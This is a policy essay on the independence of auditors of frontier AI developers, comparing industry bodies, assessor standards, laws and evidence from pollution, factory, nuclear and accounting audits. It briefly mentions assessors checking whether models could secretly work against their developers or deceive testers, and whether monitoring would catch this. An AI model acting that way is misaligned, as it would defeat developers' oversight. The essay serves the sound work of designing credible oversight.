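Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for frontier developers, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members fund and govern it. Google's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, lists work on safety research, technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to support industry standards.

The Forum mostly pools information, which is one of the four jobs an industry body might do. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. That August it also published a report on third-party assessments. The report is guidance, and each developer decides whether to follow it. The Forum does not audit its members or accredit anyone else to do so.

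Three of the Forum's members want another organisation, the Authority, which would have more power than the Forum to enforce standards and might take a direct part in testing. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, telling reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry without necessarily solving the problem.

There is still a good argument for keeping the sharing of warnings separate from setting standards and choosing auditors. A company that finds a flaw in its own model should tell other developers quickly, in case their models have it too. It may hesitate if the people it warns also set the standard it has failed to meet, or choose its auditors. The Forum can offer members a place to admit problems because it has no power to punish them.

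### The assessors already at work

Small research organisations do most of the private work at present. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine selected models, some of them unreleased, for signs that they could secretly work against their developers, and will judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
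- METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and of monitoring, both concerning OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI performs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment.

Depending on the assignment, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the engineers responsible. They get much more access than they would by testing a public product. But OpenAI chose the assessors and divided the subjects among them, and it is unclear whether anyone will combine the results into a conclusion about the company as a whole.

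The assignments also differ. Apollo Research and METR will check whether safeguards and monitoring work, which is close to what the Accord asks of an outside auditor. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing, and a reader of OpenAI's list of assessors could easily miss the difference.

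Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). An evaluator who is there every day can watch how the company handles a problem, while a visiting auditor has to reconstruct events from documents. However, an evaluator who spends months with a team may come to share its views.

Assessors could benefit from common terms because each developer negotiates with them separately. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, has published a standard for third-party evaluations that includes rules on independence. Because it represents assessors, its interests differ from those of the Frontier Model Forum. It might press for better access, but perhaps not for rules that would disqualify its own members.

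Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It promotes independent auditing and hopes to help set the standards, but performs no audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. It therefore has no audit clients to please. Its ideas will have an effect only if companies, insurers or governments adopt them. Finding enough qualified auditors is also difficult, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

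Some of these bodies may come from older professions. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has a joint offering with AIUC, a company that maintains a standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. Accountants have long checked other people's records, and an insurer loses money if it believes a flattering audit, so both could bring useful discipline. But AIUC's standard is mainly for businesses that sell or use agents, and a good result would reveal little about how a frontier developer trains its models. The Linux Foundation, best known for supporting open-source software, hosts another assurance body, the Appia Foundation.

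### How far the law recognises private auditors

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside audits. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of compliance, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of the emerging rules. These audits can be only as demanding as the rules they check. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

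Several bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none had become law by late November 2026. OpenAI supports one proposal, the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). It provides for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would check developers. Official recognition could make auditors more secure than a contract that a developer can decline to renew. How much more secure would depend on who approves the organisations, who chooses among them, and whether developers must give them access.

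The law that Amodei proposed in November would go further by having government agencies or authorised third parties audit models, with the power to block those that posed an unacceptable risk, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A private auditor with that power would do much more than report a conclusion. Its mistakes could cost a developer billions of dollars if it wrongly blocked a model, or lead to deaths if it wrongly approved one, and few firms could carry that liability. It would be safer to let private auditors gather the evidence and leave the decision to a public agency, which courts and voters can hold to account.

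Fortune reports that some people read the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors. The Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company can market AI for certain high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. But for most of these uses, the provider can do the assessment itself, which is a first-party audit.

Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026, the same day it released recommendations from a review of the OpenAI break-in. Frontier developers that want to operate there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or the thresholds for which companies would be covered, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security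 Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The evaluation requirement could create a market for private auditors, or Australia could give most of the work to its own AI Safety Institute.

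## When does an auditor count as independent?

The White House Accord calls for an "independent" auditor but does not define the word. Accountants, who have debated independence for much longer, distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if they base their conclusion only on the evidence and their honest judgement of it. An auditor is independent in appearance if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances visible to outsiders, such as who pays the auditor, would consider the auditor impartial.

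Independence rules deal mostly with appearances, because a regulator can check an evaluator's shareholdings and job history but not their thinking. These are an imperfect guide to bias, since an evaluator who owns a developer's shares might still write a scathing report about it, and one with no ties might be too timid to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disqualifies an accountant who is incapable of impartial judgement, and also one whom a reasonable investor with all the facts would consider incapable of it. The second test can disqualify honest accountants with awkward connections, but the reader of an audit report cannot tell which accountants are honest.

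*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, defines an AI auditor's independence as the absence of conflicts of interest, including those that arise when the audited company selects or pays the auditor. Hardly any private auditor is fully independent by that definition, so it is more useful to ask which conflicts remain and how badly they could distort the report.

### What can compromise an auditor

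The accounting profession's international code of ethics lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, familiarity, advocacy and intimidation. All five can arise in audits of AI developers.

Self-interest is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Suppose a small evaluation firm gets 60% of its income from one developer. Its fee is the same whatever it reports, but it may expect to lose next year's contract if it reports something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may also worry about losing access to the developer's models. This worry affects even non-profits that accept no fee, since a research group that can study unreleased models gains publications, recruits and influence.

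Self-review means judging one's own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI debug models during training, would have this problem if OpenAI later asked it to audit the same training process.

Familiarity is the trust that grows between people who work closely together or think alike. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work continuously inside developers, but accepts that this could weaken their independence. It suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the findings.

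Many evaluators also knew the developers' staff beforehand. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces shared funders and staff moves among members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the assessors' association. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

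Such connections do not prove bias, and former employees can be a company's harshest critics. The harder problem is that evaluators and developers may share assumptions about which dangers matter, and a declaration of interests would not reveal those assumptions.

An advocacy threat arises when an auditor promotes its client's cause. For example, an audit firm might tell Congress that a developer's safeguards are good enough to make a new law unnecessary, and then audit those safeguards. A trade association can hardly avoid this threat, because speaking up for its members is part of its job. It would embarrass itself if it assured senators that its members were careful and soon afterward reported that one of them was careless.

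Developers can intimidate auditors by threatening to sue them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a paper on evaluation infrastructure, notes that researchers who probe models risk legal threats and losing their access. A developer may also demand a narrower audit after the auditor has found something serious. Developers can promise in the contract not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. That would help, but a developer could still decline to hire the auditor again.

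An industry body also faces pressure from the auditee's competitors. Those that help govern the body might prefer a harsh report that delays the auditee's model, although most discussion of independence assumes that a compromised auditor will be too lenient. The auditee therefore has as much reason as the public to care who controls its auditor.

### Can a body that belongs to an industry qualify?

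ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that carry out inspections, allows for different degrees of independence. Its 2012 edition describes three types of inspection body:

- Type A bodies are independent of everyone involved. They cannot belong to a company that designs, makes, supplies or uses the items they inspect, and cannot have links to one that could influence the result.
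- Type B bodies are separate units that inspect only for their own parent organisation.
- Type C bodies also belong to an organisation that makes or uses such items, but can inspect for outsiders if there are safeguards to separate the two activities.

An industry body that wanted to be a credible third party would aim for Type A. It might qualify, because the standard permits common owners who cannot influence an inspection, and gives a cooperative with many stakeholders as an example. A body in which three developers each hold a board seat is very different from that example.

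EU product law deals with industry associations more directly. Decision 768/2008 contains model clauses for EU laws on particular products. Under one clause, a body that belongs to a business association can count as an independent third party, even if the association represents the companies whose products the body assesses. The body must demonstrate that it is independent and has no conflict of interest.

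The EU AI Act does not keep this clause. Its Article 31 requires notified bodies, the organisations that governments designate to assess high-risk AI systems, to be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has a very similar rule.

A body that belonged to an association could still argue that Article 31 does not exclude it by name. But it would have to show that it was independent of every competitor in the association. That might be possible if members had no say in its budget, staff or decisions, though it seems unlikely if competitors sat on its board.

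Article 31 covers assessments of high-risk systems, not of frontier models in general, so it would not bind the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is still the most relevant rule for an industry body, because it treats a competitor's influence over the auditor as a problem even when the company being audited has none.

### Other services, old jobs and long relationships

Most other rules focus on an auditor's dealings with the auditee. ISO/IEC 17065, which applies to certifiers of products, processes and services, forbids a certifier from designing or making what it certifies, or selling consultancy to its clients. The standard also requires a mechanism, often a committee, that represents the affected interests without letting any one of them dominate. If the certifier's managers ignore the committee's advice, the committee can take independent action, such as telling the accreditation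 body.

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier cannot make its services conditional on membership of an association. The planned Authority could not certify only its founders under this rule, and would have to accept an application from Cohere, the Canadian developer that has called the founders a cartel.

ISO/IEC 42006 covers firms that certify AI management systems, which are a company's procedures for developing or using AI responsibly. It builds on a general standard that bars certifiers from offering management-system consultancy. Where a related firm has advised the client, that general standard recognises a gap of at least two years between the advice and the certification as a safeguard. Kalkar and colleagues suggest drawing on ISO/IEC 42006 to decide who may evaluate AI. It would be a sensible starting point for governance audits, but a firm that is good at checking procedures may be unable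 to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets more specific limits for auditors of the largest online platforms. They cannot have sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters being audited in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. Their fee cannot depend on the result. They may audit the same platform for at most ten consecutive years, which may still be long enough for them to become less sceptical of it.

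US financial auditing is stricter. An accountant on the audit team cannot own shares in the client, and the partners who lead and review the audit must step aside after five years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans audit firms from selling many other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. If a company hires a member of its audit team as finance chief, the audit firm generally cannot audit that company for a year. Charnock and colleagues note that before the engagement and every year after, firms must also describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence.

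The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is vaguer, even though it covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, with some exceptions, including one for developers that search and find nobody suitable. Evaluators are adequately qualified if they have expertise, good information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The criteria do not cover shares, fees or previous jobs. The EU's AI Office has since held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

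The new American state laws also leave much to interpretation. Illinois will require auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier developers, but the law names no authority to approve them, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Taken literally, "financially independent" would exclude everyone who accepts a fee from a developer, so the requirement is presumably less strict than that. An industry body that depended on developers' subscriptions would have particular reason to worry about how a court interpreted the phrase.

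### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent third-party evaluations, in December 2025. Transluce, one of the four organisations with which OpenAI recently signed agreements, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators are therefore writing the standard that they will have to meet.

AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. No one may take part in the evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly owns shares in the company.

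Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes how someone might get round such rules. A brother and sister found an AI company. He gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a lucrative job there. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

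The example is contrived, but it shows that an auditor's independence can depend on how a standard defines family. In the SEC's rules, a person's "immediate family" includes a spouse and dependants but not a sister, who belongs to a wider category with its own restrictions. A standard that covered only immediate family in this sense would miss the sister's shares.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor of the evaluated company to control the evaluator. It requires the evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it. On that reading, an industry body run by a developer's rivals could audit the developer and comply with AEF-1 as long as it disclosed the connection.

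The AI Evaluator Forum took a firmer position in September 2026. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, its open letter, says that frontier companies should not own or govern the organisations that provide embedded evaluators. It also says these organisations should have no other significant business with frontier companies and should keep full editorial control of their reports. A body governed by developers would not meet these conditions, though the letter is not binding.

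Bak-Coleman goes too far on this evidence in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". The evidence shows connections and gaps in the rules, but no case of an evaluator softening a report. The gaps are still worth closing, and adding recent employment and job offers to a disclosure form would be fairly easy.

### Experts who own shares

Brundage and colleagues proposed a fuller set of safeguards in January 2026. Individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. Audit firms should avoid depending heavily on one client and should separate audits from consulting. People who move between audit firms and developers should observe a cooling-off period, and public registers should list conflicts of interest. Developers and auditors should also look for payment arrangements that do not make the auditor financially dependent on the company it audits. Brundage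 and colleagues wanted progress on this by the end of 2026, but the Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

The limit on income from one client is hard to apply in such a concentrated industry. Other professions typically start to worry when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and an auditor whose only clients were the Accord's six signatories would get 16.7% of its income from each.

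Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold for frontier AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could earn money elsewhere. Outside income seems the better solution, but the large, diversified firms that have it are also the most likely to sell consulting to the developers they audit, so they would need a firm rule against doing both.

Shareholdings are even more awkward. Many people who understand frontier models learned about them at a frontier developer and received shares as part of their pay. Excluding them all could leave too few competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues would forbid the lead auditor to own shares directly in the audited company, but would let other team members who own shares take part if they disclose them. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions.

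This is a reasonable compromise, but disclosure may not achieve much. Suppose only one member of the team understands a developer's monitoring system, and she owns $2 million of the developer's shares. Her opinion will probably decide that part of the audit, even though someone else signs the report. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor and suggest that requiring the lead auditor's signature might help. It would be safer to have a second specialist, who owns no shares in the developer, repeat the most important tests.

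Auditors could sell their shares instead, but former employees of a private company may be unable to do so at short notice. Anyone with an ordinary index fund may also indirectly own a little of several frontier developers. Barring auditors from holding such funds would exclude many people to remove a very weak incentive.

The rule for lead auditors also needs to cover competitors. An auditor who owns shares in one developer could profit if a critical report delayed a rival's model. With so few frontier developers, a lead auditor should have no direct stake in any of them. Charnock and colleagues sensibly suggest that cooling-off periods could also apply to jobs with the assessed developer's competitors, but they warn that long waits would make it harder to recruit evaluators.

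### Applying the rules to an industry body

Board composition is the most visible test of independence. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that companies should hold no seats on the boards of organisations that evaluate them. That would be the cleanest arrangement, and the body could still draw on developers' knowledge through an advisory committee. If developers insist on seats, outsiders should hold the majority, and directors from developers should have no part in choosing auditors, reading drafts or approving reports.

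A developer with no board seat can still threaten to stop paying, and experience in other industries is good reason to worry about who pays. The same forum post argues that no organisation should depend on a single funder. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money in a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to make the first contributions. Pooling weakens the link between a company's payment and its audit, though a contributor could still threaten to leave the fund.

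Kalkar and colleagues describe two precedents. Meta, which owns Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot withdraw the money after a decision it dislikes, but the board still depends on Meta for further contributions. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US government and the motor industry, and separate committees choose and review its research.

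Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose a law requiring companies to pay into a fund, run by an administrator that neither companies nor evaluators govern. Until such a law exists, an industry body could ask its members for several years' funding in advance. It should also settle the next contribution well before the current money runs out, so that a funder cannot use the negotiation to influence an audit.

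Staff on loan from developers have a more personal conflict of interest, because their salary, shares and next promotion may all depend on their employer. If their employer is being audited, they are close to reviewing their own work. If a rival is being audited, they have a reason to find fault and may learn things their employer would like to know. They can help write standards and build test equipment, but an industry body should not let them work on an audit of any developer. Permanent staff who came from developers need a cooling-off period, and the body should make them disclose job offers as well as past jobs.

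Developers should not choose their own auditors, because they could pick lenient ones. Stein and colleagues think that auditors appointed by a public body have more reason to do good work, but warn that even they often have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting. An industry body could assign auditors from an approved list, perhaps at random among those with the right skills, and rotate them every few years. Rotation would also limit how familiar auditors become with a developer, though each new auditor would need time to learn the developer's systems.

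At listed US companies, by contrast, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, not the managers. The Accord says each developer's independent board committee should receive the auditor's reports but does not mention hiring. The December timetable makes this worse, because companies are due to hire auditors a month before the target date for their committees to meet. Unless a company's committee meets sooner, its managers will probably choose their own auditors.

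Finally, an independent auditor needs the power to publish. Without it, the auditee can keep an honest conclusion to itself, as airlines largely can with their safety reports. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and developers to have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information, a right that has already caused disputes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a precedent, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information for it without requiring METR to get their approval before publication. An industry body should be at least as free to publish, and its own board should not be able to stop it.

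### Three funders and one audit

Suppose developers A, B and C set up a non-profit to audit frontier companies. Each gives it $10 million a year, and it has no other funding. Each also appoints one of its seven directors, and the other four are outsiders. The non-profit audits only its funders, sells no consulting, and charges no fees that depend on its findings.

Its staff now audit A. The lead auditor left B eight months ago and still owns shares in it. A technical specialist on the team owns shares in A. The full board approves the report, and A can remove trade secrets from it but not conclusions. The table shows how this arrangement would fare under each set of rules.

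| Rules | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020, Type A | Fails | Directors from developers vote on the report and can influence the outcome. |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Partly meets | It sells no consulting, but it refuses non-members and has no separate mechanism to protect impartiality. |
| EU Decision 768/2008 | Fails as described | Ties to an industry are acceptable, but it cannot show an absence of conflicts while A helps to approve A's report. |
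| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Fails | B and C compete with A, sit on the board and provide two-thirds of the money. |
| EU Digital Services Act | Partly meets | It respects the limits on other services, tenure and fees, but A's seat conflicts with the general duty to be independent. |
| US financial-audit rules | Fails | The specialist owns shares in A, and a reasonable investor would distrust A's vote on the report. |
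| AEF-1 | Fails on one clear point | The specialist must step aside. Disclosure might be enough to deal with B and C. |
| Brundage and colleagues | Fails | One-third of the money comes from A, and the lead auditor has just left B. |

Some of these problems are easy to fix. The non-profit could replace the two conflicted auditors, accept applications from other developers, and let the four outside directors approve reports on their own. It would then do much better under most of these rules, and A would lose its most direct means of influence.

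Funding is harder to fix. If each of the three equal funders provided less than 15% of the budget, governments, foundations, insurers or other clients would have to provide more than 55%, which is more than $16 million of a $30 million budget. The developers could instead commit their money for five years with no right to withdraw it. That would not satisfy a percentage limit, but it might protect the auditors better than having many funders who could leave at any time.

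Even then, B and C would be paying for an audit of their competitor. The non-profit could probably satisfy Article 31 only if B and C also gave up their influence over its budget and senior appointments. Developers that set up an audit body partly to have a say in how it works may be reluctant to give up that influence.

### The audit firms' complaint

The Accord deals with almost none of this. In November 2026, people from two established audit firms publicly complained that it leaves independence undefined. Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessor Schellman, wrote that it does not specify who is qualified to perform the assessments or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent checks on the quality of the assessors' work.

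Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN made a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He also openly makes a commercial argument, that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both firms could benefit from the rules they want. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and an accreditation requirement would give it an advantage over newer competitors. Anyone can confirm that the definition is missing from the Accord's single page, so the complaint shouldn't be dismissed, but the firms' interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy. If the companies simply borrowed the qualifications that cybersecurity auditors use, they might exclude research groups such as METR, which have much more experience with frontier models. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and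 assurance professionals bring different skills, and that neither background is enough for every part of the job.

The six companies do not need to wait for an agreed definition of independence. When they announce their auditors, they could publish who chose each auditor, what other business the auditor does with frontier developers, whether anyone on the audit team owns shares in those developers, and who can change or withhold the report.

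## Do industry-run and company-paid audits find what they should?

An auditor is hard to judge without knowing what there was to find. A company that passes an audit may be safe, or its auditor may have missed a problem or kept quiet about it. The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from audits of factory pollution, because researchers could go back and measure the pollution themselves.

### An experiment in Gujarat

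*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have needed a yearly environmental audit. For the factories in the experiment, this meant hiring a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the smoke and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

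The system had respectable safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories chose and paid their own auditors, and could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

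The researchers picked about half the factories at random and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of proper measurements and leave a small profit. Other factories reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
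- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors had apparently made up numbers that were low enough to avoid trouble but not so low that they looked suspicious. They even failed to record that some factories were very clean, presumably because it was cheaper to write down a plausible figure than to measure.

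Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

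The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator seldom threatened to close a factory that was slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. So honest audits probably reduced pollution only where a factory had reason to fear the regulator.

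The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The changes also depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can't do the work if the fee is too low, and a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. Back-checks alone might not help much if factories could keep hiring lenient firms.

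Two findings suggest that checking auditors and rewarding accuracy matter in their own right. Reported pollution had been falling but jumped when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because they began to fear back-checks there too. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

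An industry body should be wary of copying only the most convenient part of Gujarat's reform. The old system already had qualified auditors and compulsory rotation, two of the safeguards people most often propose for AI, yet its reports were still largely false.

### Who pays, and who has been before

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from distant factories often send auditors to check for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits that one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, so permanent differences between factories could not affect the results.

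Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did (about 5.9 per audit, compared with 6.5). They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Training had a larger effect. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Mixed-gender and all-female teams recorded 6% or 7% more violations than all-male teams.

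These effects are much smaller than those in Gujarat, probably in part because the studies measured different things. One firm did all the factory audits, and brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The 8% therefore mostly reflects who paid, whereas Gujarat's factories could also look for a lenient firm. Letting companies choose their auditors may do more harm than having them pay for the audits.

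An important weakness of the factory study is that nobody repeated the audits. Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors wrote down, so they cannot tell how many the auditors missed. Other circumstances that changed along with the payer could also explain some of the difference. The results fit the accounts of auditors interviewed by Human Rights Watch, some of whom said they were asked to delete findings, or to leave serious ones out of the report and pass them on orally or by email.

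Audits can miss deadly hazards. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In both of these studies, outside firms did the auditing. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the most admired example of an industry checking itself. American power companies founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when a presidential commission urged them to set and enforce their own standards.

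INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months, against criteria stricter than the legal minimum, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office. INPO had no legal power over the plants and relied mainly on peer pressure. At a yearly conference, chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The industry's insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Executives also have reason to care about the lowest-ranked plant because an accident there could turn the public against all of them.

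American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable in the decades after Three Mile Island. But the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed.

Two cases suggest that peer pressure has limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Its criticism had much more effect after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the top executives left. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, which both INPO and the NRC had missed.

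### Candour in exchange for secrecy

INPO does not publish its evaluations, which draw on frank comments from plant staff. The NRC's inspectors could read them but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. The inspectors had to make sure that the plant had reported every significant safety problem in the evaluation to the NRC. This compromise let staff speak freely to INPO without letting the company hide a serious danger from the government.

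GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own inspections, but in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. On about 12 occasions over two years, the NRC also dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of these notices was about badly adjusted relief valves that could have made it harder to shut a reactor down safely. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

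In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had given it voluntarily, and the NRC refused. A district court sided with the NRC in 1986. An appeals court sent the case back a year later because the NRC had not yet shown that the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information covered the reports (Ginsburg, 1987, *Critical Mass Energy Project, Appellant v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The district court ruled for the NRC again, and in 1991 the appeals court reversed it again, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991).

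The full appeals court ruled for the NRC in August 1992. The government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but in a different case in 2019 it made commercial information easier to withhold, even when companies have to provide it.

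A reasonable argument for the ruling is that INPO might have stopped sharing its reports if the public could read them. INPO may well deserve its reputation, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check this by comparing its ratings with what later happened at the plants. An AI body that voluntarily gave its reports to a US agency could probably keep them from the public in the same way.

### Chemicals and accounting

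The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its trade association made the programme a condition of membership, but companies assessed their own progress. In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. They found that, if anything, members were improving more slowly. The programme had no real penalties, so a company with a poor record could join and benefit from the association's reputation without changing much.

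Later, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than similar non-member plants, but that members' plants had fewer accidents. One possible explanation is that a big accident embarrasses the whole industry, while few people notice a gradual increase in emissions.

In the 2000s the association began to require certification by outside auditors, which should have made false claims riskier. But the certifiers look mainly at a company's management system, and good procedures do not guarantee lower emissions. The earlier studies provide little evidence about how well the certified version works.

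Accountants had a stricter system, but it failed more badly. From the late 1970s, American firms that audited listed companies reviewed one another's quality controls every three years. The largest firms generally reviewed each other, and none of them ever failed a review. Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. A month later, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, published a review in which Deloitte, a rival firm, had approved Andersen's quality controls. Andersen had also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, a point Tech Policy Press makes in arguing for a common fund to pay AI assessors.

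Funders of an oversight body sometimes use the power their money gives them. The accounting profession paid for the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the peer reviews. In 2000 the accountants' institute refused to fund a special review of whether the big firms were obeying the independence rules.

In 2002 Congress made the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board responsible for overseeing the auditors of public companies. The board is the usual model for an AI "auditor of auditors". Companies still pay their own auditors, and Congress did not require them to change audit firms regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of such a rule.

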